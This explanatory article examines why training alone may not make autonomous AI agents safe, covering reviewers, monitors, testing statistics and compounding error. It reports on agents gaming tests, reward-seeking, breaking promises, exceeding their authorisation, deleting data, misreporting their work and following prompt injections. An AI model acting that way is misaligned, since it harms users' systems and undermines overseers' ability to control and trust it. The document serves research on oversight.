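# Independent Oversight of Autonomous AI Agents, and Why Training Alone Is Not Enough

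## What does independent oversight of an AI agent mean?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with little or no human input between steps. Companies use agents to write and repair software, answer customers, do research and buy things online. Independent oversight means that a person or system observes the agent, can stop or correct it, and does not share its task, incentives or failures.

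People who call for independent oversight argue that good training does not make an agent safe to leave unsupervised with code, data, money and networks. Judging that view requires knowing something about what an agent does while it works and how training has shaped it.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, turns it into an agent by giving it instructions, tools and memory. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which is an action other than producing text, such as running a command or sending a payment. The harness carries out the call,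 adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. A run is everything the agent does on one task, and the record of the run lists each step.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small example. A user asks an agent to fix some failing software tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, opens the program and the test file, edits the program, runs the tests again and reports that all three now pass. That takes four trips round the loop. Larger jobs take dozens of tool calls, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds before it returns to the user. The prompt grows with every call, and a model can take in only so much text at once, so the harness eventually replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter version.

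The model in this loop acts only by writing requests, which the harness executes. An overseer, either a person or another program, can therefore inspect each request before it runs. Anthropic's harness lets developers intercept, change or block a tool call at this point. If a call is blocked, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and the agent typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The overseer therefore has to check any further attempts too.

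The harness can also try to limit an agent through instructions alone. Codex's prompt describes which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission. These instructions work only if the model follows them. An approval step or a sandbox (a closed computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach) does not rely on the model's cooperation in the same way.

### What training contributes, and when it stops

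The model's choice of tool call comes from its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside its network. Developers set these weights in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This gives the model broad knowledge, and post-training then shapes how it uses that knowledge. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward sometimes reflects which outputs people prefer, and for mathematics and code it can come from checking whether the answer is right.

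During post-training, a developer can try to teach an agent careful habits, such as staying within the task and asking before a risky step. This training ends before the agent starts a particular job. Instructions and tool results still affect its behaviour during the run, sometimes greatly, but they act on tendencies that training formed in other situations. Developers also collect feedback from real use and release improved models, but these help only with later runs.

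*Claude's Constitution* is the document in which Anthropic sets out the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models. In it, the company writes that training is "still far from perfect" and that a given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, so people need to be able to find and correct such flaws. Anthropic therefore wants Claude not to undermine the people who act as a check on it, for instance when they tell it to stop. A model with that disposition is easier to oversee, but someone still has to notice that an action is wrong and tell the model to stop.

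### Oversight and control

Laws and standards use the word "oversight" loosely. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) worry that rules such as the EU AI Act will require "human oversight" without defining it. They distinguish control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which takes place afterward or at the level of policy and governance. Oversight works by detecting failures, correcting them and giving people incentives to avoid future ones. They call the two together "supervision". The distinction draws partly on research on company boards, where control means the ability to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight means monitoring what others do without doing it oneself.

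Manheim and Homewood accept that oversight and control overlap. Oversight meant to prevent harm needs some form of control, because a person who spots a dangerous command must also be able to halt it. Their example is an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. A manager can describe the inspector as overseeing the line from outside, or as one part of a larger system that includes a person. They leave this choice to management, but ask the organisation to state plainly which method it uses and how that method is supposed to achieve its goal.

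Independent oversight of a working agent combines what they call active oversight, which is watching the agent, with control, which is the power to block its actions. Some measures provide only one of these. A cap on what a run may spend, which Anthropic's harness offers, is control with nobody watching. A board that reads incident reports every quarter exercises oversight but has no control while an agent is running.

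### In the loop, on the loop, after the loop

A person who is "in the loop" approves each action before it happens. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long worked this way by default, asking users for approval before running commands or changing files, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In theory, no other arrangement prevents more harmful actions. In practice, people become less attentive when they have to approve many actions, a problem called approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that people caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts piled up, and Anthropic has since made an automated check the default on several plans. Manheim and Homewood also object that some systems are designed to include a person only as a formality, with no intention that the person's judgement change the outcome.

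A person "on the loop" lets the agent proceed, watches, and steps in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro who runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when needed. When the work affects other teams, the engineer goes back to reviewing each item before it goes out. Depending on the stakes, a person can switch several times a day between watching the agent and reviewing each item.

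Being on the loop is useful only if the person understands what is happening and has time to act. Manheim and Homewood think this rules out human supervision of many systems, such as fuel injection in a car, which is too fast for anyone to supervise. They also regard live supervision of AI-written changes to complex software as meaningless, because even its developers often do not know what a change will do. That objection is strong against watching edits as they are made, but weaker against watching for actions whose danger is plain from the command itself, such as deleting files in bulk or sending data outside the company.

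The third position is "after the loop", where an auditor reads the record after the run ends. This suits harms that can be undone easily. Banks, for example, catch some fraud late and reverse the transaction. When the harm can't be undone, an audit can still keep a failure from recurring, warn other firms and give managers a reason to take care beforehand. Auditing depends on honest disclosure, and Manheim and Homewood point out that firms have an incentive not to look very hard.

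An AI system can do much of the work in any of these positions. A supervising agent is a reviewer if it approves or blocks an action before it runs, and a monitor if it reads the record during or after the run and raises alerts. Either can escalate a doubtful case by passing it to a person with authority to decide.

### An agent and a full disk

Suppose a company's server is nearly full and an employee tells an agent to free disk space. The agent lists the largest folders. One of them, named "backup", takes up a third of the disk, and nobody has opened it for months. The agent proposes a command that would delete it.

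The model's training text will have included many warnings about deleting backups, and its developer may have rewarded it for asking before it destroys anything. But the developer may also have rewarded it for finishing jobs, and it is hard to know in advance which tendency will prevail. The right decision depends on whether the company has another working copy, which the agent cannot learn from training. The second copy may have failed to save last week, in which case the evidence is in a log that the agent has not opened, or in an administrator's memory.

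A reviewer can check the agent's request before it is executed. Anthropic offers one that examines each tool call for potentially destructive actions, such as mass deletion of files (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). It also judges whether an action matches what the user asked for and blocks steps that go beyond the task, according to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The first test is easy here because the command is plainly destructive. The second is harder because deleting the folder really would free disk space, so the reviewer has to decide whether permission to free space included permission to delete the means of recovery. The employee's instruction does not settle that, which is a good reason to block the command or escalate it.

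The reviewer has no more information about the second copy than the agent does. Its advantage is that its job is to judge whether the command should go ahead, not to tidy the disk. How independent this makes the reviewer depends on what else it shares with the agent. Willison observed that Anthropic's reviewer also appeared to run on a Claude model, so it could share some of the agent's blind spots.

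The administrator can answer questions that the reviewer could only raise. She can test the other copy, check whether the law or a contract requires the company to keep the files, and weigh the price of a new disk against the risk of deleting them. She also has the authority, which the agent and the reviewer lack, to accept the loss on the company's behalf. Besides approving or rejecting the deletion, she can have the agent move the folder to cheaper storage or delete only the oldest versions in it. If she rejects the deletion outright, the agent receives the rejection and may try to delete temporary files instead.

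All this assumes that the agent waits for her before it acts. An engineer on the loop who checks in every half hour would probably learn of the deletion only after it happened. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* recounts a real case in which an agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a platform for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. An auditor would find the command in the record but could not restore data that had no other copy.

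The folder could just as easily have been an obsolete duplicate, in which case the block wasted the employee's and the administrator's time. Evaluating an overseer therefore requires both its miss rate (the share of harmful actions it lets through) and its false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions it blocks or flags). An overseer that blocked every action would have a miss rate of zero, but it would make the agent unusable.

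### Where the idea came from

Engineers have long used supervisory control, in which a machine does the moment-to-moment work while a person sets the limits, watches and takes over when necessary. Manheim and Homewood give the examples of flight guidance systems that crews may use only at specified altitudes and speeds and in specified weather, medical pumps with set dose ranges, and industrial robots in safety cages. People monitor all of these continuously, but human error or alert fatigue still leads to failures. Manheim and Homewood cite Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, from 1983, on the problems of putting a person inside an automated process. But those machines had narrow jobs, and their designers could write down the limits in advance. Control theory assumes a known system and sufficient feedback from it, and an agent free to run almost any command on a server is far from meeting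 that assumption.

In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, written when GPT-3 was a current language model, Tallinn and Ngo proposed "supervised delegation", a middle course between using AI as a tool and giving it full autonomy. A delegate would carry out tasks on request and make its own decisions along the way, but would have no lasting goals beyond what people delegated to it. They doubted that developers could train such delegates once and release them, because training data carries incentives that are hard to anticipate. People would have to keep monitoring and evaluating the delegates in use.

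Tallinn and Ngo doubted that people could keep up with the AI systems they supervised. Experts in chess and Go already struggle to tell an AI system's blunder from a brilliant move, and in other fields AI systems would act faster and produce more data than anyone could follow. So Tallinn and Ngo looked to AI for help with supervision, either as a tool for human supervisors or as a delegate that supervises another delegate. They called the second option recursive supervision and considered it speculative. They also saw that competition would discourage close supervision, because a system that doesn't have to stop and consult a human has a speed advantage over one that does.

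Supervision in their sense mainly collects evaluations to train later systems, and it does not delay a command that is about to run. The reviewer in the disk example combines their idea with the older engineering practice, because it is an AI system that watches and can also stop the machine.

### Two claims to test

The case for independent oversight consists of two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that training is insufficient. The strong form of this claim is that even carefully trained agents take harmful actions that are frequent or serious enough to matter. A weaker form is that nobody can yet verify whether training has worked. Anthropic relies partly on the weaker form when it concedes that it may be restricting a model whose values are trustworthy, and that it would regret this if it could check. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025),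 developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that no single failure is decisive, which is evidence that they believe at least one form of this claim. A long record of trained agents doing real work with broad access and no serious harm would count heavily against the strong form.

The second claim is that outside oversight makes up for what training lacks. But an overseer may have too little time or information, or may fail on the same cases as the agent. Manheim and Homewood warn against treating oversight or control as a sufficient answer for many of the autonomous systems now proposed, and they think meaningful supervision may be impossible in some settings. Evidence for the claim has to show that overseers catch the harmful actions trained agents actually attempt, before the damage is done, and with few enough false alarms that the work still gets finished.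 If the first claim is true and the second is false, companies would have to give agents less access or keep some tasks away from them.

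## Why is training an agent to behave well not enough?

The claim that training is insufficient rests on five premises. Rewards only approximate what designers want. Agents in use meet situations that were not in their training. Outsiders can plant instructions in the material an agent reads. A model cannot learn in training who has authorised what in a particular organisation. No practical amount of testing can show that a rare failure will not happen, so a developer cannot confirm that training has worked. People mostly disagree about how often agents go wrong for these reasons, and whether better training will make the remaining failures too rare to matter.

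### Rewards only approximate what designers want

Reinforcement learning relies on a grader, the person or program that scores the model's attempts. For coding tasks, the grader is usually a program that checks only whether the model's work passes a set of tests, so a model that alters the tests can score as well as one that repairs the program. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. Human graders have a similar weakness. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth describes how training on people's "thumbs up" ratings made chatbots better mannered, but could also make them flatter users and indulge their delusions.

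Training can also strengthen habits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, analyse this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a population. In its simplest form:

change in how common a trait is = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

The covariance is positive when attempts that show the trait tend to score higher than attempts that don't. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts end with an overconfident report of success, and the grader accepts 60% of those but only 50% of the rest. If training makes each attempt more likely in proportion to its reward, the overconfident share rises to about 23% after one round and, if the acceptance rates stay the same, to about 61% after ten. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but when Soubki and colleagues applied their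 version of the equation to language models in training, its estimates closely tracked the changes they measured.

A model would do well on almost any training task by working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model may behave impeccably as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour, so ordinary tests cannot easily distinguish it from a model that shares its developers' goals.

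To separate the two, researchers from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research changed what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and papers in which the grader rewarded one thing and someone else, such as OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference in the copies' behaviour showed whose wishes the model followed.

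They tried this on four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a single training run that included no safety training. On trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the versions often followed the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership, and on average they did so more as training went on. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

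The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the fall to 9% is the striking result. It could keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. This is good evidence that training can produce reward-seeking, but much weaker evidence of how common reward-seeking is in released models, because those do receive safety training. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied one training run and mostly short, simple tasks.

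They found a larger effect in a model that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks in a way that led it to tamper with the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15. The fictional documents never mentioned the cheats, so the models had apparently learned a more general tendency to please the grader.

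*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore why reward-seeking might spread, and arrives at the hypothesis that more varied training makes it more likely. Attending to the grader is rewarded on almost every kind of test, while a trick that suits one kind gets no reward on the others. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. The equations are too simple to give exact forecasts. But varied training is also the standard remedy for an AI model that has learned the wrong lesson, and if the hypothesis is right, that remedy also makes reward-seeking more likely.

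### Deployment differs from training

Even a perfect reward teaches a model only about the situations in its training. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. An AI system for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of disease. Both systems looked competent as long as the pattern they had learned coincided with the intended goal.

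Agents face a similar change when they start work. Training tasks usually run in a closed environment, with a grader and a clear end. A real job may involve live customer data, colleagues with conflicting wishes and no grader. Developers try to make training tasks realistic, but they can't anticipate every company's systems.

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested how widely bad behavior learned in training spreads to other situations, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. They trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. It cheated eagerly on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the regular model on ungraded alignment tests, and it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. However, it could stop refusing when the researchers presented the request as a graded task.

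Owain Evans and colleagues had found nearly the opposite in 2025. They trained a model to write insecure code, and it unexpectedly began to give dangerous and violent advice on unrelated subjects. This bad behavior spread almost everywhere, whereas the other stayed largely within graded tasks. The effects of good training may be just as hard to predict, so it is risky to assume that an agent that was careful in training will be careful in a new job.

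### How often agents cheat

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. Each test asks a model to find a hidden string of letters and numbers in a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules of the test, or leaves the scope of the task, to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI used an AI monitor to read the full record of each run. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, though none had been prompted to. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports rates of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are minimum figures, because the monitor may have missed some cases.

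One of the tests was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. That triggered a security alert but did no damage. When AISI asked models about their conduct afterwards, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, an employer who relied on an agent's own account of its work would have missed much of the cheating.

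Tests that cover more developers show much wider differences. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most public safety data comes from developers themselves, but Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

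CheatBench, a different test run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, produced different rates. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came next at 39%, and Grok reached 78%. Opus 5.5 looks nearly three times as prone to cheating on one test as on the other. A buyer can use such numbers to compare models on the same test, but they don't predict how often an agent will cheat in the buyer's own business. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that a plain instruction such as "do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating.

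### Outsiders can plant instructions

An agent's prompt contains the user's request, along with web pages, emails and files that strangers may have written. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger includes text that looks like an instruction, hoping the agent will follow it. For example, an agent that processes invoices might open one containing an instruction to change a supplier's bank details. An accounts clerk would know that an invoice can't authorize that change. The harness can label where each piece of text came from, but the model still has to decide which text to obey.

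Developers have had real but uneven success in training models to ignore planted instructions. In a contest Gray Swan organised in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that attackers beat every model at least once in every category. Instructions hidden in websites, documents or emails worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks that addressed the agent directly. A year later, 464 testers attacked 13 frontier models more than 272,000 times and again compromised every model, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. iAfrica reports that in the December 2026 tracker, attackers allowed up to 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

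A rate of 2.3% is more dangerous than it would be if failures came at random, because attackers try new wording until something works and can then use it against every company that runs the same model. In the 2025 contest, techniques that worked on the most robust models often worked on other developers' models too. A deployer can limit the damage without making the model harder to fool. If the company requires a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes bank details, the planted note won't get them changed, even if the agent believes it.

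### A model cannot know who authorised what

Some of what an agent needs to know does not exist when its training ends. A company may later decide that refunds above £500 need a manager's approval, and the manager may then go on leave and appoint a deputy. The company can add these changes to the agent's instructions, which will settle many cases. But it will forget some, and the agent may still be unable to tell whether an email claiming the manager's approval is genuine.

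An agent can be trained to notice that it lacks permission, and to stop and ask, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that this habit is hard to teach. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users about its work. The article adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests, it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

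Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* points to a likely reason. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Customers want an agent to work around a broken link or a missing file, but not a missing permission. A grader that only checks whether the job got done will reward the agent in either case.

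This premise depends less on any flaw in training than the other four do, because even an agent that always asked would need someone with the knowledge and authority to answer.

### Testing cannot certify rare failures

OpenAI's tests caught the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra because those faults were common enough to show up. Rare faults are much harder to rule out. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, and each test is an independent run of the same kind, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after *n* tests with no failures. That rate is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

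After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, or about 300 failures in a million runs. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But if it were higher than this limit, 10,000 tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million runs | Failures at 1,000 runs a day |
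|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 30 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 3 a day |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | about 2 a week |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 | about 1 a year |

Whether 300 failures in a million runs is acceptable depends on what the failures are. A company could tolerate 300 badly formatted spreadsheets, but not 300 deleted databases. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and the developer would have to repeat them after any substantial change to the model. Bridge engineers face the same statistical limits on testing, but they can also use well-understood physics to calculate how much load a beam will bear. Nobody can yet predict an agent's behavior from its weights with comparable confidence.

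The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. This is doubtful, and more tests of the same kind would not help. Running 25 scenarios 400 times each produces 10,000 runs but reveals little about a twenty-sixth scenario. Attackers look for cases the testers left out. A reward-seeking model may also behave better in a test than in real use, because it expects someone to grade the test.

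Testers must also recognise a failure when it happens. If they notice only half of the failures, the true failure rate could still be about 6 in 10,000 after 10,000 tests with no recorded failures. AISI staff read records by hand to check that cheating has not inflated their published results, but they claim only that, to the best of their knowledge, no model has cheated unnoticed.

An overseer that watches real runs does not depend on how well earlier tests imitated them. Its own miss rate needs testing, but a few hundred realistic examples of harmful actions are enough to establish whether it catches roughly 90% of them. At that rate, it would cut the 300 failures in a million runs to about 30, if its misses were unrelated to the agent's failures. Showing that the agent alone fails only 30 times in a million would take 100,000 tests without a failure.

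### How far could better training go?

The test results also provide the best argument that training could be enough. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra on Gray Swan's scenarios. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, make a substantial difference. If some developers have already brought cheating below 1% on a hard test, others can probably do the same, and the leaders may improve further.

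Researchers are also finding better ways to train. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which OpenAI mixed a small number of realistic conversations into its usual reinforcement learning, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered areas such as deception, flattery and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also reduced reward hacking, so good conduct can spread from one field to another, much as bad conduct does.

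Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, announced another approach in November 2026. Its researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers they were not supposed to open. Ordinary training taught the models to look almost every time. The researchers then used a probe, a small program that detects patterns in a model's internal activity, to penalise activity associated with cheating. According to Booth, Goodfire says the method sharply reduces the impulse to cheat, but the company has tried it only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

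Training that makes an agent safer in one respect may not make it safer in others. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that new training made the model significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to talk a model out of its rules. However, Mint reports that in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. Even a low rate of bad behaviour can matter at scale. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate of cheating to aim for is "very close to 0%", because agents get chances to cheat many times a day in ordinary work.

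If training keeps improving, better rewards and more realistic tasks could make cheating and misjudgement rare, and planted instructions might seldom succeed. A deployer could then reasonably decide that close oversight of low-stakes work costs more than it saves. For such work, it would become hard to defend the strong claim that carefully trained agents do serious harm often enough to matter. The weaker claim, that training alone is not enough, would still hold, because even a developer whose training had succeeded completely would have trouble proving it, and companies would still have to decide who may authorise which actions.

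### Why training still matters

Training is still no less important than oversight. Suppose one overseer, which misses 20% of cheating, watches two agents that cheat at the lowest and highest rates in Gray Swan's tracker. In 1,000 runs, the better agent cheats 8 times and the overseer misses one or two cases. The worse agent cheats 628 times and the overseer misses about 126. To miss as few cases with the worse agent as with the better one, the overseer could miss only about one in 400. It would also have to interrupt more than half of the worse agent's runs, so that agent might not be worth using.

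OpenAI's conduct suggests that it does not see monitoring and alignment training as alternatives. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, expanded monitoring, and strengthened alignment training.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that outside restraints should only supplement efforts to give an AI system the right goals, because a sufficiently capable system could find the flaws in any restraint. He had in mind systems far more capable than people. Today's agents have not reached that point, judging by *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In 25 of the incidents, an agent both overstepped its task and was deceptive about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer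 look. But no agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence, so METR believes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This supports oversight for now, as long as agents keep leaving the monitors and records alone, which depends partly on how developers train them.

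## What changes when an agent works for hours on an open-ended task?

A risk of error that is negligible in a single step can become substantial over a thousand steps. Open-ended work also often lacks a final test that would reveal the error. People now give agents longer and vaguer jobs than they did a year ago, and more tools for making changes along the way.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

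*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which METR uses to track the length of tasks that agents can complete. METR pays skilled people to complete a large set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

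*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make them ten times as long in a year.

A 50% time horizon of 27 hours means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person new to the project 27 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than that person on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the horizon does not show that an agent can run by itself for 27 hours. If the agent's failures came at a constant rate per hour of human work, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under nine hours, and 99% of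 the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks.

The estimates are also rough. In January, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long people would take on the others. A time horizon also measures only an agent's ability and not how it behaves, since an agent can fail a task harmlessly or break a rule while completing it.

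Agents do less well on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments.

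Naam concludes that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what agents can do. That may be right, but it is no reason to supervise agents less. If they fail at half of the longer jobs people give them, someone has to find out which jobs failed.

### Longer runs and more tools that act

There is little public data on how long agents run unattended. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports Anthropic's statement in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat app in that time. That statement describes what was possible rather than ordinary use.

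One person may have to follow many hours of agent work a day. According to OpenAI figures reported by Infobae, the company's average researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May, and two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. At eight hours per workday, 5.7 workdays is about 46 hours of agent work. A researcher who did nothing else for eight hours could give each of those hours about ten minutes of attention.

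These totals add up parallel runs, so they do not show how long any single agent goes unchecked. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*.

Agents have also gained more power to change things. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which directly edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. If an agent can only search and read, a person can check its report for mistakes before relying on it, but an agent with a payment tool can send money before anyone checks its work. More of an agent's errors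 now have immediate effects, though the 65% doesn't directly measure danger, since editing a scratch file also counts as an action.

### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of making a serious error at each step, and the steps are independent. As with repeated tests, the chance of *n* steps without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one serious error in the run is:

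1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance of a serious error per step | Over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

An agent that avoids serious errors on 99.9% of steps will probably make at least one in a run of 1,000 steps. To keep the risk for the whole run to 1%, it could make only about one such error per 100,000 steps. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300,000 test steps without an error to show that the agent met this standard.

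An agent's errors are not independent, since its chance of failing depends heavily on the task. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 1% of steps on a tenth of its tasks, and none on the others. Its average error rate is 0.1%, but only about 10% of its 1,000-step runs contain an error, with about ten errors in each. If every step had the same independent 0.1% chance of error, 63% of runs would contain one.

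A company that knew which tasks were risky could concentrate its oversight on them. If it didn't know, rerunning a failed job with the same agent would help little, and a hundred copies of the agent working on similar tasks would tend to fail together.

Agents also correct themselves. METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems, and an agent that never recovered from a mistake would make little progress. If the agent with a 0.1% error rate repairs 90% of its serious errors before they do harm, the risk over 1,000 steps falls from 63% to about 10%. An overseer that stops 90% of the remaining errors would reduce it to about 1%, provided it does not tend to miss the same errors as the agent.

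Self-correction only helps, however, while an error can still be undone. An agent can fix a faulty line of code an hour after writing it, but it cannot take back a payment or an email. The rate of irreversible errors therefore matters most for oversight.

### What users report

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to do most of the sorting and found 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect or want. They excluded cases where the agent simply lacked the ability to do the job. The posts described 6,623 failures, which they divided into 23 types.

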